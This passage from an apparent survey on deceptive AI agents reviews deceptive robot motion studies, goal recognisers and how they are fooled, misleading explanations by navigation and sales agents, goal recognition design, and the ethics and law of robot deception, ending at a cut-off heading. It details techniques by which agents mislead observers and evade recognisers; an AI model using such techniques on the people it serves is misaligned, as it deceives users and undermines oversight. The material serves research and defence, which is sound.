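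A low probability from a goal recogniser can't replace these questions. The planner often chose its path to lower that probability, so a low value may show only that the planner worked. People also use different evidence from a recogniser. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* describes earlier experiments in which people often recognised goals quickly and correctly from movements that were far from optimal, and took longer with optimal ones, which a cost-based recogniser should find easier. A recogniser can also make people look harder to fool than they are. In Liu and colleagues' tests, people still favoured the decoys at a point when the program had identified the true goal.

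### Robots that reach for the wrong bottle

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa's *Deceptive robot motion* (2015) reports seven studies of misleading movement, extending their 2014 conference paper, *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*. Their robot predicts the observer's beliefs by comparing costs, much as in the shorter formula, and adjusts its path to keep the predicted probability of its true goal as low as possible throughout.

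The researchers began by asking six people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a disc on a screen. The six exaggerated the disc's movement towards a wrong goal in 67 per cent of cases, switched between goals in 14 per cent and kept the goal ambiguous in about 5 per cent.

In the next study, 234 people each watched one clip of the disc, which stopped early, midway or late, then named its goal and rated their confidence. The disc followed the robot's computed path, the animator's path, a path drawn by one of the six participants, or a straight line. All three deceptive paths misled significantly more people than the straight line. However, 65 per cent of those who saw the late clip of the computed path named the right goal. The participant's path kept people fooled for longest. It hovered around the wrong goal before leaving it, a trick the robot's model cannot represent.

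Dragan and colleagues then compared three computed strategies, with 313 people and six stopping points. Exaggeration misled people most, followed by ambiguity and then switching. The model had predicted that the ambiguous path would make the two goals seem about equally likely. Many viewers were unsure, but a surprising number were very confident that the disc was "clearly" heading for one side, even though it was moving straight up the middle. A prediction of 0.50 may therefore mean that viewers split evenly between the goals, even if many of them feel certain.

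A study with a robot arm and 120 people gave a similar result. The arm reached for one of two bottles, and the deceptive movement misled more people than the direct one. When the arm turned towards its real target, some viewers thought it was only adjusting its grip. A few others named the right bottle from the start, but their reasoning about how the arm bends was wrong. A tester who recorded only which bottle each person chose would miss both kinds of reasoning.

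People can also be fooled without suspecting that anyone meant to fool them. In another study, 12 people played a game where they had to guess which bottle the robot arm would take and grab it first. The arm moved directly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards, seven players thought the robot had misled them on purpose, three thought the arm had to move that way, and two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand. On average, the players trusted the robot less after the deception and rated it a better opponent. They also rated it more engaging, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for testing several ratings at once.

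### When the robot tries it again

The final study gave 51 people six rounds with the disc. One group saw it exaggerate its motion towards the wrong goal every time, and another saw it stay ambiguous. For the third group, it exaggerated towards the wrong goal in the first round, then at random either did so again or pointed clearly to the true goal in each later round. The researchers stopped each clip halfway, asked people to guess the goal and then showed the rest, so they could learn from their mistakes.

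In the first round, exaggeration fooled everyone who saw it, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40 per cent. By the sixth round, exaggeration was much less effective, and the ambiguous path misled significantly more people. When there are two goals, a robot that always points to the wrong one is as informative as an honest robot once the observer notices the pattern.

Dragan and colleagues derived the random strategy from a simple game. The robot lies or tells the truth, and the person trusts or distrusts it. The robot wins a point if she guesses wrong and loses one if she guesses right. If the robot lies half the time, she can't do better than chance by always trusting it or always distrusting it.

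This strategy led to more wrong guesses than any other over the six rounds, but the sequence probably helped. The disc pointed to the wrong goal in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6, so anyone who trusted it throughout would have been wrong four times out of six. With three lies in six rounds, the same person would have been wrong half the time, which is about how often the ambiguous path succeeded. Dragan and colleagues expect the two strategies to be indistinguishable over a much longer series.

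People changed how they interpreted the exaggerated movement over just six rounds, whereas the learning observer described earlier had 400 journeys to adapt. In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues found that research on making agents' behaviour interpretable had so far considered only one-off encounters.

### Explanations that change people's choices

Testing a misleading explanation requires a similar comparison. In *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025), 50 people chose a route from maps showing several routes and their travel times, then saw a navigation agent's recommendation and chose again. The recommended route was typically longer than the others, as it might be if a shopkeeper had paid to have drivers sent past his shop.

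Each of the first four agents in the table used a different style of explanation. The researchers designed the fifth, agent X, to follow their own guidelines against deceptive explanations.

| Agent | What it offered with its recommendation | How often people changed route | Share who would install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A long, truthful account of route planning in general | Over 43% | 40% |
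| B | A comparison with worse routes only | Over 43% | 38% |
| C | General formulas for travel time | 15% | 6% |
| D | Flattery about the driver's taste | 18% | 4% |
| X | A table ranking the routes by speed, with no explanation | 10.7% | Not offered |

Agent A succeeded as often as agent B without saying anything false. Agent A would have passed a test that checked only whether its statements were accurate.

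Masters and colleagues emphasise that 88 per cent of participants changed their minds at least once. The rates per trial are more informative, because the 88 per cent figure depends heavily on the number of trials. If people had a 15 per cent chance of changing route on each trial, 80 per cent of them would change at least once in ten trials.

The experiment used each person's own first choice as the baseline, so it can't fully separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. Agent X comes closest to giving only a recommendation, but it also showed the speeds in a clear table, which made its bad advice easier to spot. The difference of more than 30 percentage points between agent X and agents A and B therefore includes the effect of the table.

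The researchers also measured people's choices, not their beliefs. Someone who took the longer route may have believed it was better, assumed the agent knew about traffic, or not cared about a few minutes. A tester could find out whether the explanation misled people by asking them which route they thought was fastest and why they had switched.

### Simulated users and real ones

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models to simulate the participants. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with conversations between an AI agent and 290 real people. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, played both sides in the simulations.

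In two of the five scenarios, a job candidate negotiated salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the agent had a reason to hide something. In one, a sales agent could sell more by not mentioning that a product was unsuitable. In another, an agent representing a health organisation had a motive to play down travel restrictions.

The researchers varied the agent's warmth, expertise, adaptability and ability to infer the other person's beliefs. They also varied its transparency, meaning whether the user occasionally saw the agent's written reasoning. In the simulated negotiations, the candidate's personality influenced the results most. With real people, the agent's characteristics mattered more, especially its transparency.

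The sales scenario shows how much a result can depend on who takes part and who judges. The table shows how much more or less truthful the agent seemed when its reasoning was shown.

| Customer | Judge | Effect on rated truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | A language model | Lower |
| Real | A language model | Higher |
| Real | The customer | Lower |

A developer who tested only with simulated customers would conclude that visible reasoning makes the agent less truthful, while one who had a language model judge real conversations would conclude the opposite.

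The customers' lower ratings don't necessarily mean that the agent misled them more. Someone who reads an agent's reasoning about what to leave out has good reason to call the agent untruthful, and may be harder to fool as a result. A direct test would be to ask customers whether the product suited their needs, then compare their answers with the information the agent was hiding.

These results are tentative. Each scenario had 58 real participants spread over five versions of the agent, or fewer than 12 per version. The method used to estimate causes doesn't provide significance tests, and 265 of the 290 people scored high on agreeableness, so the study provides little evidence about less agreeable users. Cohen and colleagues also warn that the patterns may differ with other language models.

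### Observers that lose confidence

An observer who suspects a trick can look for wasted effort, but Masters and Sardina found that standard recognisers handle this sign badly. Suppose the agent on the grid steps right to (1,0). With β at 1, Ramírez and Geffner's original formula gives the true goal a probability of 0.81. The agent then walks in a four-step loop back to (1,0). The loop brings it no closer to either goal, yet the probability rises to 0.88.

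The rise occurs because the formula limits the credit it gives for efficient behaviour. When the agent is efficient, this limit narrows the gap between the goals' scores. A loop adds the same cost to every goal, which moves the scores into a range where the limit has little effect, so the gap widens.

Recognisers that use the ratio of two costs have a different problem. Suppose one goal is 10 steps away and another is 5, and the agent walks in a 10-step loop back to the start. The scores are 10/20 for the far goal and 5/15 for the near one, so the far goal gets a probability of 0.60, even though the agent is no closer to either goal.

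Masters and Sardina wanted a recogniser that would become less certain in such cases. They first had to define wasteful behaviour for an observer who doesn't know the goal. Their example is a cook who might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasteful only if the goal is one of the other dishes, but heating the oven is wasteful for all three. Their rationality measure captures this by using whichever goal makes the behaviour look most efficient:

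rationality = the highest value, over all goals, of (optimal cost of the goal) / (lowest cost of the goal given everything observed)

The rationality measure equals 1 if the behaviour so far is optimal for at least one goal, and falls as the agent wastes effort. As it falls, the recogniser lowers its confidence but keeps the goals in the same order. The following figures come from a simplified version that sets β equal to the measure and uses the plain cost-difference formula. When the agent first reaches (1,0), its rationality is 1 and the true goal's probability is 0.88. After one loop, the rationality is 0.71 and the probability is 0.81. After two loops, they are 0.56 and 0.75.

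This helps less against a well-planned deception. On the misleading route through (−2,6), the agent's rationality stays at 1 until that cell, because the agent is following an optimal path to the decoy. One step after it turns back, the measure drops to 0.83. In the simplified version, the decoy's probability at that cell is then 0.84 instead of 0.88. The recogniser can use the drop to warn the observer, but only after the agent has misled her for eight steps. An agent that goes up to (0,6) and then right never triggers a warning, because its whole route is optimal.

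An observer might do better with evidence beyond an agent's actions. In *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents Through Planning and Gaze*, Le and colleagues (2021) inferred people's goals from both their actions and where they looked. They tested their models on data from 30 people playing a navigation game and 40 playing the board game Ticket to Ride, and one model gave promising results in both. Gaze would not help an observer of a robot that plans without moving its cameras.

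### Attention, memory and beliefs that last

A deceiver can also use a goal recogniser, if it predicts a person's mistakes. In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) try to model what a fallible observer will believe, which may differ from what the evidence supports. The observer in their model can see everything but doesn't notice or remember all of it.

In the model, the observer takes in only one of the things competing for her attention at each moment. Her memories fade, and information that seems irrelevant to the possible goals fades sooner. When she forgets how the journey began, she judges it from the earliest point she still remembers. The model also includes confirmation bias by making her confidence depend on how well the latest observation fits what she expected. An agent can exploit her limited attention by putting extra effort into making a misleading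 event more noticeable.

The largest change is that this observer uses her last conclusion as her next prior, whereas standard recognisers start each calculation from the same priors. Masters, Kirley and Smith applied this change to the meandering walk from Ramírez and Geffner's paper. The observer still favoured the wrong goal after the agent had reached its real goal.

The same thing happens on the two-goal grid with β at 1. The table compares two misleading routes of equal length.

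| Route | P(true goal) on arrival, fixed priors | P(true goal) on arrival, updated priors |
|---|---|---|
| Left to (−2,0), up to (−2,6), then right | 0.9997 | 0.000006 |
| Up to (0,6), left to (−2,6), then right | 0.9997 | 0.999994 |

On the first route, the agent spends seven steps in the column through (−2,0), and each one strengthens the observer's belief in the decoy. The four steps that favour the true goal come too late to reverse that belief. On the second route, the observer switches to the true goal only when the agent is one step away from it, whereas with fixed priors she would have switched at three steps. An observer of this kind can therefore stay fooled inside the radius where, according to the earlier formula, the true goal always looks most likely.

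She reaches these conclusions by counting the same evidence repeatedly. The cost of the journey so far already reflects every earlier step, so combining it with a belief based on those steps counts them again. A careful observer would use only the new information at each step and end up with the fixed-prior result. Masters, Kirley and Smith accept that this updating may be an error, but think people predictably make it. They point to an earlier experiment in which people ruled goals out too quickly and then held on to their conclusions too long.

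The calculation doesn't show that a real person would still believe in the decoy after seeing the agent turn away from it at (−2,6). A tester could check this by stopping the video after the turn and comparing viewers who saw the whole route with others who saw only the final stretch.

### Changing the map

A defender can change the surroundings, rather than improve the observer, so that agents reveal their goals sooner. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) define a map's worst-case distinctiveness as the longest an agent can hide its goal, measured as the greatest number of steps it can take while still following an optimal path to more than one goal.

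On the two-goal grid, this number is 6, because an optimal agent can walk straight up to (0,6) before it has to turn left or right. If the defender blocks (0,1), the agent can't go up from the start, so its first step must be right if it is heading for (4,6) and left if it is heading for (−4,6). The number of hidden steps falls from 6 to 0. Both goals are still 10 steps away, so honest agents walk no further than before.

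Keren and colleagues give the example of an airport where passengers enter a hall and walk to the gates for either domestic or international flights. A passenger who takes a shortest route can walk four steps before revealing which gates they are heading for, and one well-placed barrier reduces this to zero. The method searches for the greatest reduction possible without lengthening the shortest route to any goal, and then for the fewest changes that achieve it.

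The number for two goals can be calculated by imagining two travellers who leave together, one for each goal, and counting each step they share as slightly less than two separate steps. On the grid, a shared step might count as 1.95 instead of 2. The joint plan with the lowest total keeps the travellers together for six steps and totals 19.7 instead of 20. The reduction has to be small enough that neither traveller would take a longer route to stay with the other. An ordinary planner can then find the plan, and the point where the travellers separate gives the answer.

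The guarantee depends on the agent taking an optimal route and on the observer seeing every step. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) relaxes both assumptions. If the sensors don't cover the cells beside the airport entrance, a passenger can take one step unseen despite the barrier, but one extra sensor solves this.

Passengers who may take up to two extra steps can hide their goal for six steps instead of four, and the single barrier makes no difference. Keren and colleagues report that three barriers bring the number of hidden steps back to 0. Some of these barriers presumably work in only one direction, since a passenger with two spare steps could otherwise step the wrong way and come back. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* extends the approach to agents whose limited resources lead them to choose worse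 routes and whose actions have uncertain results.

On the two-goal grid, an agent with two spare steps can hide its goal for eight steps, with or without the block at (0,1). With the block in place, for example, it can go left to (−1,0), up to (−1,2), right to (0,2) and up to (0,6). After these eight steps, it can still reach either goal in four more.

The agent can also use the two spare steps to appear to head for the decoy. It can step left, go up to (−1,6) and then walk right to its true goal, which takes 12 steps. With β at 1, an observer who ranks goals by probability gives the decoy a probability of 0.88 from the first step to the seventh. An observer who trusts the barrier completely does worse, because she becomes certain of the wrong goal after one step. Without the barrier, she would have remained undecided if the agent had taken the free route up the middle.

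The barrier does force an agent to walk two extra steps to hide, when before it needed none. A longer wall would add more. If the defender blocked every cell from (0,1) to (0,7), an agent that started up the left side would have to go round the top of the wall, for a route of 16 steps. It could still step left and come straight back, for a total of 12, but that would mislead an observer only briefly.

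## Deciding whether an AI system may be designed to mislead

A test can show that an agent misleads people, but not whether anyone should build it. In *The Ethics of Robotic Deception*, Ronald Arkin recalls that reactions were divided when his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology published methods for robots to decide when and how to deceive. *Time* magazine listed the work among the top 50 inventions of 2010, while other writers called it foolhardy and a terrible mistake.

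Arkin sets out two standard positions without taking a side. Followers of Immanuel Kant hold that lying is wrong in itself. Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences, so they can approve of a rescue robot that lies to calm someone who is panicking. *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018) lists four kinds of deceptive robot that Arkin's group had built: robots that hid from an enemy, misdirected competitors, pretended to be strong, or deceived people to benefit them. Arkin asks how anyone could restrict such techniques to their intended uses, and notes that researchers still had no guidelines.

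Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell argue in their 2017 chapter *White Lies on Silver Tongues* that robots need to be able to deceive if they are to live among people. They would judge a false statement by its ulterior motive, meaning the goal the speaker puts ahead of telling the truth. By that standard, a rescue robot that saves time on the radio by falsely saying a door is blocked is better than a robot that breaks a cup and calls the replacement a birthday present. But the person who hears the statement usually cannot check the motive.

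### The doctor who withholds information

Medicine should offer some of the best examples of lies that benefit the people who hear them, if such lies exist. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest that the doctor-patient relationship may be the only one in which people have regarded white lies as useful or even necessary. The Hippocratic *Decorum* tells doctors to conceal most things from their patients, because many have got worse after learning about their condition. The physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a patient has no more right to all the truth than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag.

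Suppose a patient has a one in three chance of recovery, and her doctor believes that she will give up on a hard course of treatment if she knows this. He tells her truthfully that the treatment has started well, but doesn't tell her the figure. If he is right about her, this improves her chances. But although he knows more than she does about the illness, he doesn't know more about what matters to her, and she might have used the figure to decide whether to have the treatment at all, or how to spend the next few months.

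Courts have protected this kind of choice. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), an English surgeon didn't tell a patient about a 1 to 2 per cent risk of paralysis. The court held him liable without requiring her to prove that she would have refused the operation had she known. By analogy, a robot's designer couldn't excuse a lie by showing that the teammate would have agreed to the plan anyway. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also report that support for withholding bad news has fallen significantly among both doctors and patients.

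Placebos are a harder case for opponents of deception, because a treatment with no active ingredient can relieve symptoms if the patient believes in it. The ethical guidance that Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite allows placebos only when the condition often responds to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient strongly needs some prescription. Placebos also depend on trust, so they stop working if patients learn that doctors often prescribe them. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this cumulative harm, because each lie that comes to light makes patients less likely to believe the next doctor, even though a single lie may do little damage.

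The analogy with medicine gives the rescue robot only limited support. Hippocrates and Holmes defend withholding information, which is closer to Fetch's shortened explanation than to saying that a clear door is blocked. Doctors have also justified withholding the truth as a temporary way to help the patient recover and make her own decisions again. Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge that people's relationships with machines generally lack this aim. A rescue worker can already make her own decisions but needs accurate information to make them well.

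They also exclude the lies doctors tell to hide mistakes. A designer can't exclude such lies so easily, because the rescue robot's excuse about the door would hide a bad plan just as well.

### The care robot that gives a comforting answer

A woman with advanced dementia asks a care robot where her mother is. The robot could tell her that her mother died many years ago, which might cause her great distress, or it could say "they'll come tomorrow". Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, take this reply from research on human carers. It is an example of therapeutic lying, in which the carer lies for the benefit of the person receiving care. In the early stages of dementia, carers are usually advised to remind people of the date, the place and their own circumstances, but later such reminders may only upset them.

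Andreas Matthias proposed conditions for acceptable lies by healthcare robots. As Cox and colleagues summarise them, a lie should serve the patient's interests, increase her autonomy, cause no harm and be transparent. The comforting answer probably serves the woman's interests this evening. If she remembers it and waits at the window tomorrow, it will have done some harm. It could increase her autonomy only indirectly, if being calm helps her choose more for herself. The robot can't be transparent with her without undoing the comfort, but it could tell her family and carers what it said. Someone could also have asked her, early in her illness, whether she would want such answers later.

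*Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) found that caregivers and researchers, rather than people with dementia, usually decide what deception is acceptable. The few studies that asked people with dementia mostly relied on their reflections afterwards.

Wang and colleagues also describe Rebecca Dresser's scale of deception, which runs from distraction and redirection to outright lies. Dresser accepts outright lies only as a last resort to prevent physical or psychological harm. On this view, the robot should first try something milder, such as asking the woman to tell it about her mother. Human carers sometimes lie because they have no time for a longer conversation, but that justification is weaker for a robot that can sit with one resident all evening.

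Therapeutic lies can also come to serve the staff. To get a resident to dress or wash, carers may falsely tell her that her family is coming. Cox and colleagues cite a Norwegian study that classed white lies as "informal restraint", alongside distraction, pressure, offers and threats. Some homes also sat residents in deep, low chairs that they couldn't get out of. Cox and colleagues suggest that well-staffed homes could avoid some of these practices, which makes it harder to justify building them into a robot.

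A robot would also need to judge how impaired each resident is, since a lie that comforts one person might insult another. Because a therapeutic lie can lose its effect with repetition, the robot might need to be free to invent new ones. If the robot caused harm, the company behind it could face legal claims from every home that used it.

Robots may mislead people with dementia without saying anything false. A robot seal that responds to stroking can seem to enjoy it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of such interactions but found too little evidence to say which design features cause false beliefs. Cox and colleagues cite research on robot pets in nursing homes, where those involved in the care worried about this kind of deception beforehand but mostly felt comfortable once they had seen the pets in use. That finding doesn't establish what residents believed.

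The consequences of believing the robot matter too. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked 100 lay people and 22 ethics experts about deceiving an older adult who was sorting pills and a child who was playing the board game Connect Four. The experts answered according to five ethical theories. When the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, lay people were significantly less willing to deceive the adult than the child, and so were the experts under four of the five theories. When each had made only one mistake, the difference was significant under just one theory, the ethics of care.

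The experts' results rest on few answers, especially because Chen and colleagues excluded the "uncertain" ones, which made up 22 per cent of responses about pills and 38 per cent about the game. But the overall pattern is sensible, because a robot that praises a badly sorted pillbox could kill someone, while one that lets a child win a game does little harm if the child believes it.

### What people say about misleading a teammate

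According to the argument from benefit to the team, people should accept being misled for a goal they share with others. Chakraborti and Kambhampati ran the main survey on this question, the rescue-team study, with 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 49 considered a human who misled a human teammate, 50 considered a robot that misled a human, and 48 considered a human who misled a robot.

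Each person answered seven questions on a five-point scale from disagreement to agreement. The table summarises the published results.

| Is it fine to... | Human misleads human | Robot misleads human | Human misleads robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Falsely report an area as searched? | Split | Split | Split |
| 2. Do so if the teammate will probably find out? | Split | Split | Split |
| 3. Falsely say that a door is blocked? | Mostly positive | Mostly positive | About 60% positive |
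| 4. Do so if the teammate will probably find out? | No longer positive | No longer positive | Still positive |
| 5. Give a true reason that played no part in the decision? | Over half positive, 15% opposed | More support | Most support |
| 6. Block the teammate's way to change her route? | Ambivalent | More support | About 60% positive |
| 7. Do so if the teammate will probably find out? | Less support than in question 6 | Less support than in question 6 | Less than in question 6, but still the most of the three groups |

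Chakraborti and Kambhampati combined the answers and found two camps in every group, one for misleading a teammate and one against. The combined answers were almost the same whether a human or a robot misled a human, but positive answers rose by about 10 percentage points when a robot was misled. People seemed to care more about who was misled than about who did the misleading.

Some caution is warranted in interpreting that difference, because a gap of 10 points between groups of about 50 people could easily arise by chance on any single question. Combining seven questions helps, but less than asking seven times as many people would.

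Sreedharan and colleagues later summarised the study by saying that lay users seem open to such deceptive behaviour when it is guaranteed to benefit the team. The condition is fair, since participants were told in the questions that the behaviour improved the team's performance or explained the plan more effectively. But the word "open" obscures the split between the two camps. Support was also clearest for deceiving a robot, which is little help in deciding whether robots may deceive people. Support for the white lie about the door disappeared when a human teammate would probably find out. It would be more accurate to say that many people accepted some of these behaviours, especially towards robots, when told that the behaviours helped the team.

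The questions also asked participants whether it was fine to mislead a teammate, but not whether they would agree to be misled themselves. Someone who approves of a time-saving lie may change their mind if it makes them walk a longer route.

In a later survey that used three scenarios, people accepted a robot's lie about the outside world if it spared someone pain, but rejected lies about the robot's own capabilities (Brewer Gillham, 2024, *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*). They might therefore accept a care robot telling a resident that her mother is coming tomorrow, but object if the robot said it missed her mother too.

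### Practices in which people expect to be misled

A footballer who falls for a feint has no grounds for complaint, because players accept feints as part of the game. Kim, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, apply similar reasoning to chatbots that negotiate prices. Under their test, a lie is unethical if it meets three conditions:

1. The speaker doesn't believe the statement.
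2. The speaker asserts it to the listener.
3. Given the conventions of their society, the listener can reasonably believe that the speaker is inviting her to trust it.

In an example from Kim and colleagues, a car dealer says that nobody in the area can buy the car for less than $25,000, then offers it for $24,500. The buyer replies that her budget is $20,000. Both are lying, but Kim and colleagues consider these lies permissible because neither person expects the other to believe them. They consider it wrong for the dealer to say falsely that mechanics have recently certified the airbags, because he would be breaching a trust that he has invited.

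This test doesn't depend on who benefits. The van driver from the opening example hasn't invited the thieves to trust her route, so she may mislead them. A rescue robot's report to a teammate invites trust, so a false one is wrong even if it saves time. The comforting answer in the care home also fails the test, because the woman has every reason to believe the robot. Anyone who defends that answer must argue that a test designed for negotiation is too strict for dementia care, although Kim and colleagues suggest extending it to other settings, including clinical interviews.

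They also use an economic model to predict how much a sales chatbot will exaggerate. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the weight that buyers give to the chatbot's words, let ℓ be the amount of exaggeration, and let c(ℓ) be what it costs the company, for example in lost reputation. The company gains from exaggerating until the cost of one more dollar of exaggeration equals the weight that buyers give it:

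c′(ℓ) = α

Suppose α is 0.5 and c(ℓ) is ℓ²/4000. Then c′(ℓ) is ℓ/2000, and the chatbot exaggerates the car's value by $1,000. Buyers who know this subtract $1,000 and aren't misled. But a newcomer to the country who takes the claim literally will overestimate the car's value by $500, because she gives the claim a weight of 0.5. The argument from consent works only for people who know the convention, and it is weakest for the people whom the exaggeration could harm most.

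Kim and colleagues think a lie about price may be permissible in the United States but not in Scandinavia, where negotiators may expect full disclosure. People might also trust a chatbot on subjects where they would doubt a human dealer, so a company would have to survey its customers before letting the chatbot lie. The proposed safeguard requires the chatbot to be truthful when the assurance of trust is below a threshold. This seems to be a slip, because under their own test the chatbot should be truthful when the assurance is above the threshold.

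A deeper problem is that companies can change the conventions. If enough sales chatbots lie about discounts, buyers will stop trusting those claims, and the lies will then pass the test even though buyers never agreed to be lied to.

Explicit consent might avoid this. A rescue team could agree before a mission that its robot may give false but simple reasons over the radio. Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask what such an agreement would look like, and what the legal consequences would be if the lie went wrong. The agreement could also reduce trust in everything else the robot said. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) describes an experiment with displays that automated vehicles use to communicate with people outside them. Participants who learned that the display might deceive them trusted it less, whether or not it actually deceived them.

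The loss of trust can quickly outweigh the benefit. Suppose the robot makes 100 reports a day, and one of them is a white lie that saves 30 seconds. If its teammate knows about the agreement and spends five seconds checking each report, she loses more than eight minutes a day.

### Misleading an adversary

Thieves who plan to rob a van aren't entitled to know where it is going. Arkin thinks people widely accept deception in war for similar reasons, and cites Sun Tzu, Machiavelli and a US Army field manual. The US Office of Naval Research funded his group's work. Honesty could also help an adversary defeat the agent and do harm.

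This argument covers only real adversaries, and the agent's designer decides who counts as one. A shopkeeper, for example, might see a driver who wants the fastest route as an obstacle to his sales. Other people may also be watching, so a delivery robot that feints towards one street to lose a thief may mislead a cyclist on the same road. The argument is therefore strongest when the agent can limit the false impression to the adversary, as the truck in the first section tried to do with its choice of packages.

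### Autonomy and the power of the designer

*Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), a paper on using bots in behavioural research, describes deception as a way to bypass a person's autonomy. The person still makes the decision, but the deceiver has chosen what the person knows when making it. This is true even when the lie helps the person.

Psychologists nevertheless allow deception in experiments if the benefits justify it and they eventually tell the participants. Economists generally forbid it, largely to protect the trust of future participants. The psychologists' rule would be hard for the rescue robot to satisfy, because someone would have to tell the human teammate about the lie. Survey respondents supported the lie about the door only when she was unlikely to find out.

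Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that an artificial agent needn't feel bad about lying, and offer this as one reason designers might consider deceptive behaviour for machines when human teams have managed without it. But guilt also protects people, because a company that wants its staff to lie has to find willing employees, and any of them might report it. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes whistleblowing as one of the things that make it hard to hire people to lie. A deceptive AI system doesn't resist in this way, and it could tell personalised lies to millions of people who have no way to compare or check them.

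### A truthfulness standard for AI

Evans and colleagues propose holding AI systems to a stricter standard than people. Laws against fraud and similar wrongs often require proof that the speaker meant to deceive or that the statement did harm. An AI system's intention is hard to establish and harm is hard to trace, so their standard prohibits negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

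They also considered requiring a system to say only what it believes, but that would be harder to check and would reward a developer whose system came to believe convenient falsehoods. Under the standard they prefer, the rescue robot's claim about the door would be a violation, and nobody would need to establish why the robot made it. A false report caused by a broken sensor would be a violation only if the robot should have noticed the fault.

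They also think a stricter rule has fewer drawbacks for machines than for people, because people can monitor AI systems more closely than they monitor each other, and an AI system's freedom to lie matters less than a person's.

Evans and colleagues divide useful falsehoods into two groups. Fiction and simplified lessons still work if the audience knows they aren't literally true, so a system can introduce them with a caveat. Falsehoods in the second group work only if the listener believes them. They include ones told to protect someone's privacy, to stop a psychiatric patient from hurting himself or to praise a bad haircut.

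For the second group, they suggest that a system could refuse to comment. It would have to refuse consistently, because a personal assistant that says "I can't discuss that" only when there is something to hide reveals that there is a secret. Society could also discourage people from asking machines intrusive questions. Where neither is enough, the law could allow supervised exceptions, such as a court order for undercover police work. The system would then have to be truthful about when it may state falsehoods.

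The case for letting chatbots lie is weaker if they can decline to answer. Kim and colleagues argue that a chatbot that never lies can leave both sides worse off. In their example, an honest dealer states his lowest price at once and loses the sale because the buyer doesn't believe him. But he could have opened with a higher offer, declined to discuss his limit and lowered the price in steps. None of this would have been lying, because an offer isn't a claim about the lowest price he would accept.

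In dementia care, the equivalent would be to change the subject. If the woman keeps asking, the choice is again between a painful truth and a comforting lie. A supervised exception could allow the lie for a particular resident, with a record that her family and an inspector can read. This has a clear advantage over a general permission to lie, because someone other than the manufacturer would decide when lying was allowed.

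Evans and colleagues acknowledge that whoever judges truthfulness could misuse that power for propaganda or censorship. The standard covers only false statements. It would prohibit most of the invented explanations described earlier, but it wouldn't stop a robot from walking towards a decoy, because the robot hasn't stated anything. A navigation agent could also obey the standard while sending drivers past a shop and giving them a long, accurate account of route planning. Regulating those cases requires a rule about the effects of behaviour, which would raise the problems of proof that Evans and colleagues wanted to avoid.

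### What the law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act regulates deceptive AI systems by their effects. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when those techniques substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people, or be meant to lead them, to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, which also requires significant harm, covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on these bans in February 2025.

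A chatbot that lies about airbags could meet all the conditions. One that exaggerates its lowest price probably wouldn't, because the harm is small. The comforting answer in the care home may not lead to any decision. The Act's preamble also says the bans shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, for example with the explicit consent of patients or their legal representatives. It isn't clear whether a care robot's conversation would count as treatment.

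Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the preamble, providers should take account of groups who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The duty covers only the fact that the system is AI, so it doesn't require a chatbot to reveal that it may lie about prices, or a robot that its route is meant to mislead.

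The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. In international armed conflicts, Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, applies to states that have joined the protocol. It permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting him to believe that the law of war protects him, or requires him to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. Examples in the article include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

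Like Kim and colleagues' test, the rule depends on whether the deceiver has invited a particular kind of trust. A convoy of autonomous vehicles may drive towards the wrong town to draw the enemy away, but it may not pretend to surrender and then open fire. A planner that only looked for the most convincing false goal might well choose a false surrender, since enemy soldiers who believed it would have to hold their fire. Its designers would have to rule out such plans before the search began.

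## Safety risks of building agents that can mislead

The thieves who watch the cash van are an easy case because they are clearly adversaries. In other cases, the agent or its operator has to decide who counts as an adversary, and may decide wrongly or dishonestly. The agent can also be wrong about the world, or take a trick that was allowed in one job and use it in another where people expect the truth.

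### Misleading the wrong people

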